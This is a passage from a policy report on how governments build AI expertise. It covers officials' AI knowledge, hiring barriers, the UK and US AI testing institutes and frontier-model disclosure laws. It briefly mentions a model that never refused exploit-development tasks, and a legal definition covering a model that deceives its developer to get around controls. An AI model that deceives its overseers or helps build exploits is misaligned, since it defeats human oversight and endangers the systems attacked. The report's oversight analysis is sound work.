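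| Who acted | The Treasury and Federal Reserve warned banks; the White House set up a task force; the Commerce Department later imposed export controls | Services Australia worked on securing the portal; the government ordered a review and planned a regulator | The NSA called for a faster switch to post-quantum encryption; the two companies brought forward their own |
| How long it took | Officials warned banks in the week of the announcement; CISA still had no access two weeks later | 83 days from the breach to OpenAI's email, then nine more to reach the prime minister's office | Unknown from discovery to first report; three days from the NSA's public warning to the companies' statement |

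## What officials know about AI, and why governments struggle to hire experts

When governments received the encryption warning, they already employed people who could understand it. It is harder to say whether they have comparable knowledge of AI, because most surveys measure whether officials use AI rather than how well they understand it. An official can write good prompts without knowing how little a passed safety test proves.

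### What surveys of officials measure

The largest dataset comes from the AI Readiness Check, a free online self-assessment from Apolitical, a British learning network for public servants. The check takes about six minutes. Officials class themselves as leaders, users or implementers (people who deliver AI projects), and the tool then measures their proficiency in four areas, according to GovInsider's *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles*. Apolitical (2026) counted 5,000 respondents from 26 countries in 2025.

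In its summary of the results, Apolitical reports that 76% of respondents used generative AI tools. Only 26% of implementers said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI, and 41% of leaders said their organisation had a plan for buying AI systems. Apolitical's earlier report, *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025), found that 37% of implementers had a plan for improving their own knowledge.

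The respondents chose to take a questionnaire about AI on a site that offers AI courses, so they are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The 76% is therefore likely too high for officials in general. The 26% is more worrying for the same reason, since less interested implementers presumably know even less about ethical frameworks. The answers are also self-reported, and people who say they are familiar with a framework may not be able to apply it.

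ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, reports a separate survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought governments used it effectively. Google sponsored the survey, and its charitable arm supports the programme behind the Readiness Check. Google sells AI to governments, which may help explain why both exercises treat low adoption as the problem.

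In France, 74% of public servants said AI could not do any part of their work, according to a Euronews (2026) report on what appears to be the same survey. This is one of the few published results about what officials think AI can do. Those whose jobs involve reading and writing documents are almost certainly wrong, and officials who believe AI can't do any of their work may find it hard to take a warning about a much more capable system seriously.

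Researchers have also studied senior officials. In *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) examined attitudes to the technology in the Australian bureaucracy. Participants came from 22 federal, state and territory agencies and took part between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Australian National University's summary of the same title. In *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, Dickinson, Hart and colleagues describe mixed views and say some agencies have yet to adopt the tools. In a related study, ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, reported a concern that officials might accept AI outputs without question.

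All of this research is about using AI at work, so it can't show how many officials understand frontier risks. It also covers only public servants, not legislators. A better survey would give both groups a short test, with questions such as what a government could still do after a developer had published a dangerous model's weights.

### Two United Nations claims, traced to their sources

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) goes further than the surveys. It states that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. Its executive summary is a little more cautious, saying that "many advanced economies" lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

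The panel's only source for the claim about staff is *Global AI governance*, a policy paper by Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024). It examines why countries find it hard to cooperate on AI, and contains no count or survey of governments' technical staff. The closest it comes is a remark that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated. The panel's claim may well be true, and its 40 specialists from around the world are in a good position to judge, but the citation makes their judgement look like a measurement.

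The panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions about governing AI. Its source is the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which took the figure from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory group.

The advisory group found that seven countries were party to all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined, and 118 were party to none. UNCTAD lists the initiatives as AI principles from the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

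So the figure measures formal participation in a selection of initiatives, several of which are run by groups that most countries can't simply join. The selection left out two UN General Assembly resolutions and a recommendation on AI ethics that, as Roberts and colleagues note, all 193 UNESCO members adopted. A later news story from UN Geneva (2025) used stronger wording, describing the 118 countries as missing from global discussions altogether.

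By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, and the African Union had adopted a strategy for the continent, according to Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). But participation in AI governance is a poor guide to expertise. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter of the countries that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools.

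### Why a specialist might not take the job

The shortage of expertise is easiest to see in hiring. An engineer at an AI company who wants to work for the US government must first find a suitable vacancy, and there are few. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016. Just over 1,600 of them, or slightly under 3%, explicitly mentioned AI.

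The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such jobs. From the start of 2025 to the report's publication in April 2026, they posted only 160 full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Listings are an imperfect measure because an agency can hire an AI specialist under a vaguer title, but vague titles are also part of the hiring problem. Brookings found that some recent advertisements for people to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology, so an engineer looking for AI work might overlook them.

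If she finds a government job, it will probably pay much less. In 2026 the main federal pay scale stops at $197,200 a year, while leading AI companies have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000. She would take a pay cut of at least a third, not counting company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Competition for people like her has long been growing. UNCTAD reports that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020.

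Brookings lists slow hiring, particularly for jobs that need a security clearance, among the main barriers to recruiting AI experts into the federal government. It adds that applicants need insider knowledge of how federal hiring works. A company can make an offer within weeks, while a clearance involves a background investigation. A clearance also normally requires US citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign-born researchers in American AI companies.

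Her shares in her former employer could also limit her work, because US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. If she keeps the shares, she may have to stay out of decisions about that company, which could be the decisions the agency hired her to improve. She could sell, but shares in a private company are often hard to sell quickly. Rules on what she may do after leaving government could also discourage her from joining. These rules exist for good reasons, but they most affect the people with the most recent experience of frontier models.

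A researcher considering a government job might also wonder whether she would have enough computing power. Studying large models requires a lot of it, and companies own most of it. According to UNCTAD, industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside the Defense Department spent $1.5 billion. A researcher who can't run experiments will soon fall behind her former colleagues, and her advice will become less useful. Government testing institutes therefore have to offer computing power as well as salaries.

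Finally, she would have limited room for promotion and perhaps little job security. Under President Biden, the government began a hiring drive that it expected to bring in about 250 AI specialists and supporting staff by summer 2024, with 500 more planned over the following year. In early 2025, President Trump's administration began cutting the federal workforce. New employees are easier to dismiss during probation, which can last up to three years. Brookings can't establish how many of the new specialists lost their jobs, but anyone considering a similar offer now will know about the cuts.

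Governments in poorer countries find it even harder to compete for experts. Okolo and Raji describe talented researchers leaving for foreign technology hubs, where companies pay more and have better equipment. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka must compete with these companies too, usually with a much smaller budget.

### What the shortage does to government

The shortage of experts affects how the US government oversees its own AI. Agencies must publish information about testing, monitoring and appeals for AI systems that are the principal basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of these high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information. Understaffing probably explains only part of this, since agencies may also neglect a rule that nobody enforces.

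Agencies also rely heavily on contractors, who had helped develop 72% of the deployed systems for which Brookings could find this information. An agency that lacks its own experts can't easily tell whether a supplier's claims are accurate. The paper *Position* (2024) warns that governments without enough technical talent could write registration or disclosure rules that burden researchers without making products safe.

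Funding is also slow. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year starts, so an agency has to predict what staff and tools it will need long before it can pay for them.

Sector regulators, which oversee industries such as energy, aviation or finance, already know their industries. A water regulator, for example, is far more likely than an AI company to know what happens when a pump fails. But these regulators tend to lack people who understand AI models. Britain relies on them particularly heavily because it has no general AI law. In February 2024 its government announced £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise, a sum the House of Commons science committee called clearly insufficient. Divided equally among ten regulators, it would pay for perhaps ten specialists at each regulator for one year.

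The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has stronger powers but similar trouble competing for staff. The Commission planned for it to employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. When the office began recruiting specialists in 2024, it offered temporary contracts and accepted only EU citizens. The citizenship rule excluded most of the Americans, Britons, Indians and Chinese who work for the world's leading developers, although the office needed people able to question those companies.

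### Advice offices inside legislatures

Legislators need technical advice of their own, partly so they can question what ministers and companies tell them. From the early 1970s, a specialised body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), advised the US Congress. A board of twelve members of Congress governed it, with equal numbers from each party and chamber. With help from outside experts, its staff produced about 750 reports, which usually set out policy options without choosing between them.

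A new Republican majority in Congress stopped the office's funding in 1995. The office's supporters considered it cheap at about $22 million a year. Critics thought it duplicated other bodies' work and was too slow, since a full assessment could take more than a year and Congress might vote before it appeared. Such delays would be an even more serious problem for AI, although a permanent staff can brief a committee long before finishing a report.

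Congress never created a direct replacement. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gradually took up technology assessment. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team. That same year, a review ordered by Congress recommended strengthening these two bodies instead of reviving the OTA.

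This arrangement covers much of the lost work, and an audit office has the advantage over the OTA that it can compare what agencies promise with what they do. But the GAO audits the whole government, while the OTA worked only on technology. Legislators also get advice from fellows whom charities pay to work in their offices, but this depends on the donors staying interested.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has been steadier. It started in 1989 with charitable funding, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. POST is best known for short briefings on research, which outside experts review before publication, and it hosts doctoral students on temporary fellowships. Its small size limits what it can do, so while it can explain frontier models to members of Parliament in a four-page briefing, it has no means of testing them.

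### How the remedies have worked

Special pay is the most obvious remedy, but governments can be slow to adopt it. In 2014 Congress allowed the US Department of Homeland Security to create a separate system for hiring and paying cybersecurity staff, and the department launched it only in November 2021. The seven-year wait was longer than the EU took to propose, pass and start enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers. Governments should create a pay scale for AI experts before an emergency, because designing one is a large administrative project.

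Higher salaries also need funding. US drug regulators get part of their funding from fees that drug companies pay to have their products reviewed. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel links this dependence to faster approvals but also to more drugs being withdrawn after going on sale. AI developers could afford similar fees. A levy that doesn't depend on how quickly the regulator works might avoid some of the pressure to approve products fast.

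Faster recruitment is a cheaper option, and the US government has had some success with it. Brookings found that nearly 33% of AI job listings used expedited procedures, compared with 17% of other technical listings. Agencies have also tried pooled certification, which lets several agencies hire from one list of vetted candidates. These measures shorten the wait for candidates but do nothing to retain them once hired.

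Training is by far the most common remedy. The OECD found that 32 of 36 countries had AI training programmes for government, but only 13 offered training in using AI for policymaking. The United Arab Emirates made one AI course compulsory for all 54,000 federal public servants, according to Apolitical (2025), whose programme provides the course. In a New Zealand survey reported by the NZ Herald, only 12% of public servants had received any AI training at work. A short course for everyone could help staff recognise that they should phone a superior if they get an unusual email about a website flaw, but it won't enable them to reproduce a dangerous test result, which takes years of specialist experience.

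Countries and agencies can also share experts. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it to serious risks. National authorities can also call on these scientists, so a small member state doesn't have to hire its own specialist in every field. But in a Europe-wide emergency, all 27 governments would want their help at once.

Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation for a fixed period, avoid much of the pay problem if the original employer keeps paying their salaries. Britain brings private-sector experts into ministries this way, and Singapore also sends its officials to work in companies. Canada recently relaunched its exchange programme and aims to bring in 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields. The United States prefers fixed-term appointments, such as those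 in the new US Tech Force, which recruits people for two years.

These programmes can bring in people quickly, but von Knebel does not measure how much expertise remained after those people left, and warns that temporary help may leave an agency more dependent on outsiders. Brookings likewise wants fixed-term schemes to supplement long-term jobs. Someone hired for two years has time to build a useful testing tool, but may not have time to teach someone else to maintain it, especially if the permanent post is vacant.

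### Whether borrowed staff bring industry's outlook

People hired from AI companies may bring the companies' assumptions with them, and they may go easy on a firm they hope to return to. Von Knebel cites research finding that regulatory commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of its interests in their final year in office. Even staff who aren't corrupt may favor a company because they trust their former colleagues and share their idea of what counts as a reasonable risk.

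The EU's group of outside experts on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of whom were ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group's final guidelines left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. A more balanced group might also have dropped them, but this group's makeup made the result hard to trust.

In reply, von Knebel cites studies suggesting that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. If so, an official who wants a job in industry has a reason to become good at regulating it. Keeping industry staff out could also increase the danger of regulatory capture, because government would rely on what companies choose to tell it and have fewer people able to spot omissions.

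The reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. A seconded engineer who teaches officials to read test results does little harm even if she admires her employer, because they can check what she tells them against other sources. Letting her decide whether that employer may release a model is much riskier. Von Knebel recommends building permanent expertise inside government and publishing the reasons for accepting or rejecting outside advice, as Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators do. Both measures require at least a few permanent government experts who can tell when the seconded ones are wrong.

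## Government institutes that test AI models

A government testing institute gathers scarce AI specialists in one place, so that each ministry doesn't have to find its own. The two best-known are UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Both can tell ministers what a model can do without relying entirely on the company that built it, though they can't force a company to hand over a model.

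### How a test becomes advice

Testing usually begins with a voluntary agreement between the institute and a developer. In May 2026, CAISSI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISSI's staff evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

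The staff then give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into a piece of software. They often need a version with some safeguards turned off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The institute sends its findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release, and to officials, who may need to warn hospitals or banks. It sometimes publishes them too.

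CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the centre didn't need an agreement with its developer, Z.ai. The staff ran the model on their own cloud servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They then compared its abilities with those of American models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, using versions that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards.

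Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. On a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The centre also tested them on a private benchmark it had written itself, whose answers were therefore unlikely to have leaked into training data. On that benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The centre judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

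The staff also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. An official who saw only the first result would overestimate the model's safeguards.

An institute still sees much less than a developer does. It tests the version it receives, for as long as the company allows, and the company may change that version before release. Testing time can also be short. GLM-5.2 had been out for 22 days when CAISSI finished assessing it, even though CAISSI could use the model without restrictions.

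Neither institute can order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. Transformer points out that nobody in the US federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Its findings matter only if a developer cooperates or another part of government acts on them.

CAISSI's mandate also limits its work. According to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include loss of control, although Mengesha and colleagues found the largest gap in what governments could improvise for that class of emergency.

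### The British and American institutes compared

Transformer reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISSI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a government technology fund, which had lent it $10 million to cover two years. Transformer's ratio implies a budget of just under $90 million for UK AISI.

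ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year and says this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British figure of about $80 million. This ratio differs from the earlier one mainly because it leaves out the loan. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years, so $10 million may now be the better figure for CAISSI.

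Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the country's AI minister. If Transformer's ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISSI has around 30.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Roughly $80–90 million, judging by the two ratios | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff |
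| Legal status | A government body with no regulatory powers | A centre within NIST, the US standards agency, with no law defining its role |
| Access to models | Depends on companies' cooperation | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| Influence | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and it works closely with cybersecurity officials | Its tests apparently had little effect on the decision to block Mythos and Fable |

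American officials make limited use of CAISI even though Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical experts in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But the safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

This evidence is suggestive but imperfect, because the companies choose what to print and CAISI may have reported findings too sensitive to publish. Still, the British institute very likely finds more vulnerabilities, since it has far more people to look for them.

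### What the American centre would cost

IFP, the think tank that called the US government "largely unprepared" for Mythos, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the Trump administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. A limited version would cost $26 million but could run only basic evaluations and would have little time to work with industry or other governments.

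IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's budget, to cover benefits and other running costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person. It then estimates how much staff time each of four workstreams needs, and adds support staff, contracts and computing. The table applies IFP's percentages.

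| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| **Subtotal for the four workstreams** | **$52.0 million** |
| Support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff | $5.2–8.7 million |
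| Other overheads, at 10% of all staff costs | $5.7–6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of everything above | $6.3–6.7 million |
| Computing, at 8% of the same base | $5.0–5.3 million |
| **Total** | **About $74–79 million** |

This is $5–10 million short of IFP's total. To reach $84 million with the same percentages, the centre would need about one support worker for every four technical staff, so IFP may have included more managers and administrators than its stated ratios suggest.

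If the workstreams consist entirely of staff costs, $52 million would pay for about 148 people. That is plausible next to UK AISI's 100-odd technical specialists, especially since IFP used the British institute as a comparison. But several of the assumptions could change the total considerably:

- **Pay.** IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. If half the staff earned $300,000, closer to what leading companies advertise, and everything else rose in proportion, the total would be about $107 million.
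- **Overheads.** The 1.8 multiplier already covers many running costs, so the extra 10% may count some of them twice. Removing it would cut the $84 million to about $76 million.
- **Computing.** About $5 million a year seems low for a centre that IFP wants to test every important model, domestic and foreign, and to experiment until it finds each one's highest abilities. Companies may provide free access to their own models, but the centre has to run downloadable ones itself.
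- **The life of a test.** IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs major updates, which would let staff move from writing tests to running them. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models in the comparison scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests could barely tell them apart. Writing new tests is probably a permanent expense.

IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. This looks too high, because the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government. Matching a British budget of $80–90 million would therefore cost about $320–360 million.

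Despite these problems, the estimate is good enough to show that CAISI can't do all its assigned work on $15 million. It's much less useful for choosing between, say, $70 million and $110 million. It also depends on the assumption that the centre should do everything in the Action Plan, whose recommendations don't bind any agency.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, close to IFP's limited version. It prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos. It could also move money from elsewhere in NIST without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of that. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the money they can move and leave less for NIST's other laboratories. The centre's small budget is therefore partly the administration's choice.

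### Why the centre has had three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) presented the new centre as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research.

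That name marked a change of policy, as Lutnick moved the centre's focus towards national security and foreign AI. Its current mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This is in tension with testing, because finding a serious fault in an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict it.

The latest name seems to reflect only a change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The official reason was that the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order uses the existing legal definition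 of artificial intelligence to define Super Intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems as before.

By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, almost certainly because of this order. The order exempts statutory documents, but no statute mentioned the centre, so the administration could rename it without asking Congress.

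### Who controls the centre

The administration can also replace the centre's leaders easily. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that, while Burns was still joining, it had decided to go in a different direction.

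Burns had recently worked for Anthropic and as director would have overseen tests of its competitors, which was a reasonable argument against him. But the department did not give that as its reason for replacing him. It praised the scientific leadership of his successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Commerce officials said his appointment had always been temporary and that they expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job alongside his own.

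### The June order and the halt to publication

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a separate process for testing frontier models. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies have to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

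The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft of the order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

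Thirty days is a tight limit. CAISSI needed 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. An assessment of that length would leave about a week for officials to respond and the developer to fix problems. The process is also based only on hacking ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group tasks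 that CAISSI was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported giving the NSA a role but wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

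Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), so the halt can't have been absolute. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, which would fit Budd's request and the centre's mandate to assess foreign AI. Publishing weaknesses in a downloadable Chinese model also doesn't break any agreement with an American company.

The exception was broader, though, because the assessment also included scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a test of building software exploits, for instance, Mythos earned 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. ABC News still described the centre in November as having stopped publishing its research. The evidence suggests that officials ended routine publication, especially of reports devoted to American models, but allowed at least one report on a Chinese model.

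The administration has been secretive about its own plans too. It finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. The order doesn't require publication, but until the framework is published, outside researchers can't judge whether the threshold for a covered model is sensible, and smaller developers may not know what the government would ask of them. In May, the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

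### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a report by The Information, a technology news site. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, so the White House had been involved since at least the spring.

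In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Neither former official gave an example of this in the published account, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it happened, because they now see so few of the centre's findings.

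### The case for secrecy and central direction

Institutes have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack. Even a summary can be useful to criminals. Defenders could learn from the GLM-5.2 assessment that the model would help develop exploits without refusing, but so could any attacker who read it. Companies may also share more about unreleased models if they trust officials to keep the information confidential.

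Classified testing also has technical advantages. The NSA could compare a model's attacks with methods known only to intelligence agencies, and it has far more hacking experience than a small centre in a standards agency. When Mythos appeared, some agencies had access to it and others with an obvious need did not. A single process for deciding who gets a model and who warns the companies at risk should reduce that problem.

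A White House official made a similar argument about the centre's leaders, telling The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring them closer to the White House, where decisions on AI are made. Some supporters of the change think it could also bring the centre more prominence and money.

Britain's experience partly supports this argument. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer treats such links as a source of influence. It would be inconsistent to praise Leung's access to the prime minister but object to any American equivalent. The more important question is whether experts with such access can still report bad news and let others check it.

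There is much less reason to keep general results secret than attack methods. CAISI published Mythos's scores without explaining how to reproduce its exploits. It could do the same for other American models once they are on sale, and give Congress the sensitive details in private. A pause while officials set up a new process is easier to defend than one that continues months after they finish the framework.

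### Putting the centre in law, or moving it

Several proposals in Congress would give CAISSI a firmer legal basis or more money. The table gives their status as of July 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts the centre's role in law, raises its funding to $20 million and orders a study of moving it out of NIST | Considered by the House Science Committee in late June |
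| Great American AI Act | Authorises $100 million, moves the centre out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department, and has it license private auditors of AI models | A draft, not yet introduced |
| EPIC Act | Creates a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work | Reintroduced in the current Congress |
| Transfer to another department | Moves the centre to the Energy, War or State Department | Under discussion among some legislators |

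The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest of these bills and had made the most progress. Legislators tried to add more money, but a procedural rule held them to the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is less than IFP's limited version of the centre would cost. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced.

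The Great American AI Act would make much bigger changes, including requiring frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed this, which made the draft harder to pass, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Even if Congress authorised $100 million, it would have to appropriate the money in a separate law.

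The EPIC Act could fund fellowships and joint research faster than the federal budget can. It also carries a risk, because the companies whose models CAISI tests could become donors to its parent agency. IFP, which supports the bill, expects the centre's core work to remain publicly funded, which would limit this risk.

Moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would address a different problem, which is that the department exists to promote economic growth, so its leaders may be reluctant to publicise a fault in a successful American product. The Energy Department is the most natural alternative because it has supercomputers and long experience with national security research. The War Department, as the Pentagon is now known, has military expertise, but Anthropic might hesitate to give its unreleased models to a department it has been fighting in court. Any move would also disrupt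 a small team that has already lost two directors in a year.

Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to abolish, and might help it recruit people who worry about job security. But that wouldn't by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have replaced Burns and stopped the reports unless the law gave the director a fixed term and required publication. A law wouldn't guarantee funding either. The Office of Technology Assessment was established by law, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

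## AI companies as a source of information and warnings

UK AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its developer provides it or anyone can download it. Most of what officials know about unreleased models therefore comes from the developers, who also have the most to gain or lose from what governments conclude. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay a profitable release, while a finding that only a few careful companies should build such models can greatly benefit those companies.

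According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Developers also set their own thresholds for what is too risky to release, and nobody outside the companies verifies them. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check. Drug companies also run most of their own trials, but a regulator can demand the data and keep the drug off the market.

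### What companies must now disclose

Several new laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Most disclosure rules start only at release, but the most capable models may spend months inside a company before then.

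The laws also require developers to report incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a public safety authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
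| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

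The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, as similar to the other two state laws. The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help while the company is unaware of the problem, as OpenAI was for weeks after the Medicare breach. The definition of an incident matters even more. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to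 get around controls also counts if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it to California.

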